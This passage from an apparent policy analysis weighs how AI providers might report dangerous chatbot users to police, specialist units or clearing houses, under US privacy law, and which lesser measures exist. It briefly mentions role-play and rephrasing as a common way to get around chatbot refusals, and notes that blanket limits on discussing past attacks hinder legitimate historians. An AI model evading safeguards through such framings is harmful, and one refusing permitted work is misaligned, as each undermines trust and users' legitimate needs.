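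The decision could change if, for example, User B falsely claimed to work at a laboratory, asked how to buy ingredients without leaving a record, or asked when a particular building is full. Each would give a reviewer more specific grounds for a report than stubbornness. Without such grounds, a report would rest on little more than the subject of the questions, and in the United States it might break the Stored Communications Act.

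### Who should receive the report?

How low the threshold can reasonably be depends on who receives the report, because a specialist quietly checking a purchase does much less harm than police sending a patrol car to the user's house.

Local police are the best recipients for a report about User D. They can reach the named place within minutes, and they may already know the person, as the police in Tumbler Ridge did. But few local officers can tell whether a list of chemicals is alarming, and an officer who enters a flat containing a toxin may be hurt.

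A national specialist unit is better suited to User C and User E. The FBI set up a Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate in 2006 and trained coordinators in its field offices, who can consult scientists and question suppliers. In the same year Britain set up the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, where police and mental-health staff jointly assess people obsessed with public figures. A unit for chatbot referrals would need expertise in both weapons and mental health, because a person who claims to have made a poison may be dangerous, delusional or both. It would also need a quick way to pass urgent cases to local officers.

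Van Dort's tip line is a version of the intermediary clearing house. Diab objects that its experts would still read fragments of conversation without knowing the user's real circumstances, and that it would depend on companies scanning everyone's chats. The objection about fragments holds if the clearing house can only reread what the provider sent. It is much weaker if the staff can compare reports from several AI companies and chemical sellers, or ask the police what they already know about a person. Diab is right about scanning, but companies already scan chats and would keep doing so without a clearing house.

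An American clearing house run as a private non-profit would also probably need Congress to write a new exception, because the emergency exception only lets a provider send messages to a governmental entity. Congress wrote a separate exception for reports to NCMEC, the clearing house for child abuse material. A court might still treat the new body as part of the government, as the Tenth Circuit treated NCMEC in *Ackerman*. Its staff could then need a warrant to read anything that the provider's reviewers had not read.

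### What a provider can do without reporting

For users below the threshold, Cheon and colleagues suggest warnings, account restrictions and directions to counselling. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI is limiting what ChatGPT says about past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. OpenAI is also working on stricter limits for users it believes to be under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent. These limits don't involve accusing any user, but they will hinder some historians.

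The 21 prosecutors who wrote to AI companies want a stronger response when a user combines an interest in firearms with violent or suicidal intent. According to ABC News, the chatbot would switch to a "crisis protocol" that the user could not undo by rephrasing the request or calling it role play. This would block a common way to get around refusals, but it would also catch a novelist writing a scene. A bill that the California State Assembly passed before it stalled would have addressed this problem by pausing the chat until a person reviewed it.

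A crisis line could help User D, who may be lonely or desperate, but it would do little about User C, who is calmly collecting materials and may not be in distress.

Keeping records is probably more useful for User B, because the police could get a warrant for the chats if they later had a reason to suspect that user. De Mello Barreto compares such records with the customer and transaction records that American banks must keep. The Supreme Court upheld the banking law in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see those records. AI chats are more intimate than bank records, so a similar rule would need tighter limits on what providers keep and for how long.

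De Mello Barreto also wants a central system for warning other developers, since a banned user can move to another model. The Stored Communications Act would make it easier for a provider to share User B's email address with another AI company than to share the chat. A company that received only the address would know whom to watch but not why, and an innocent chemist could lose access to several AI systems because of one mistaken suspicion. Any such system would need an appeals process covering every company warned.

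Closing User C's account is the riskiest of these measures when the user may already have materials, because the closure could alert the user, as the ban alerted the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Before closing the account, the reviewer should therefore decide whether to make a referral and ask the police whether closing it would interfere with an investigation.
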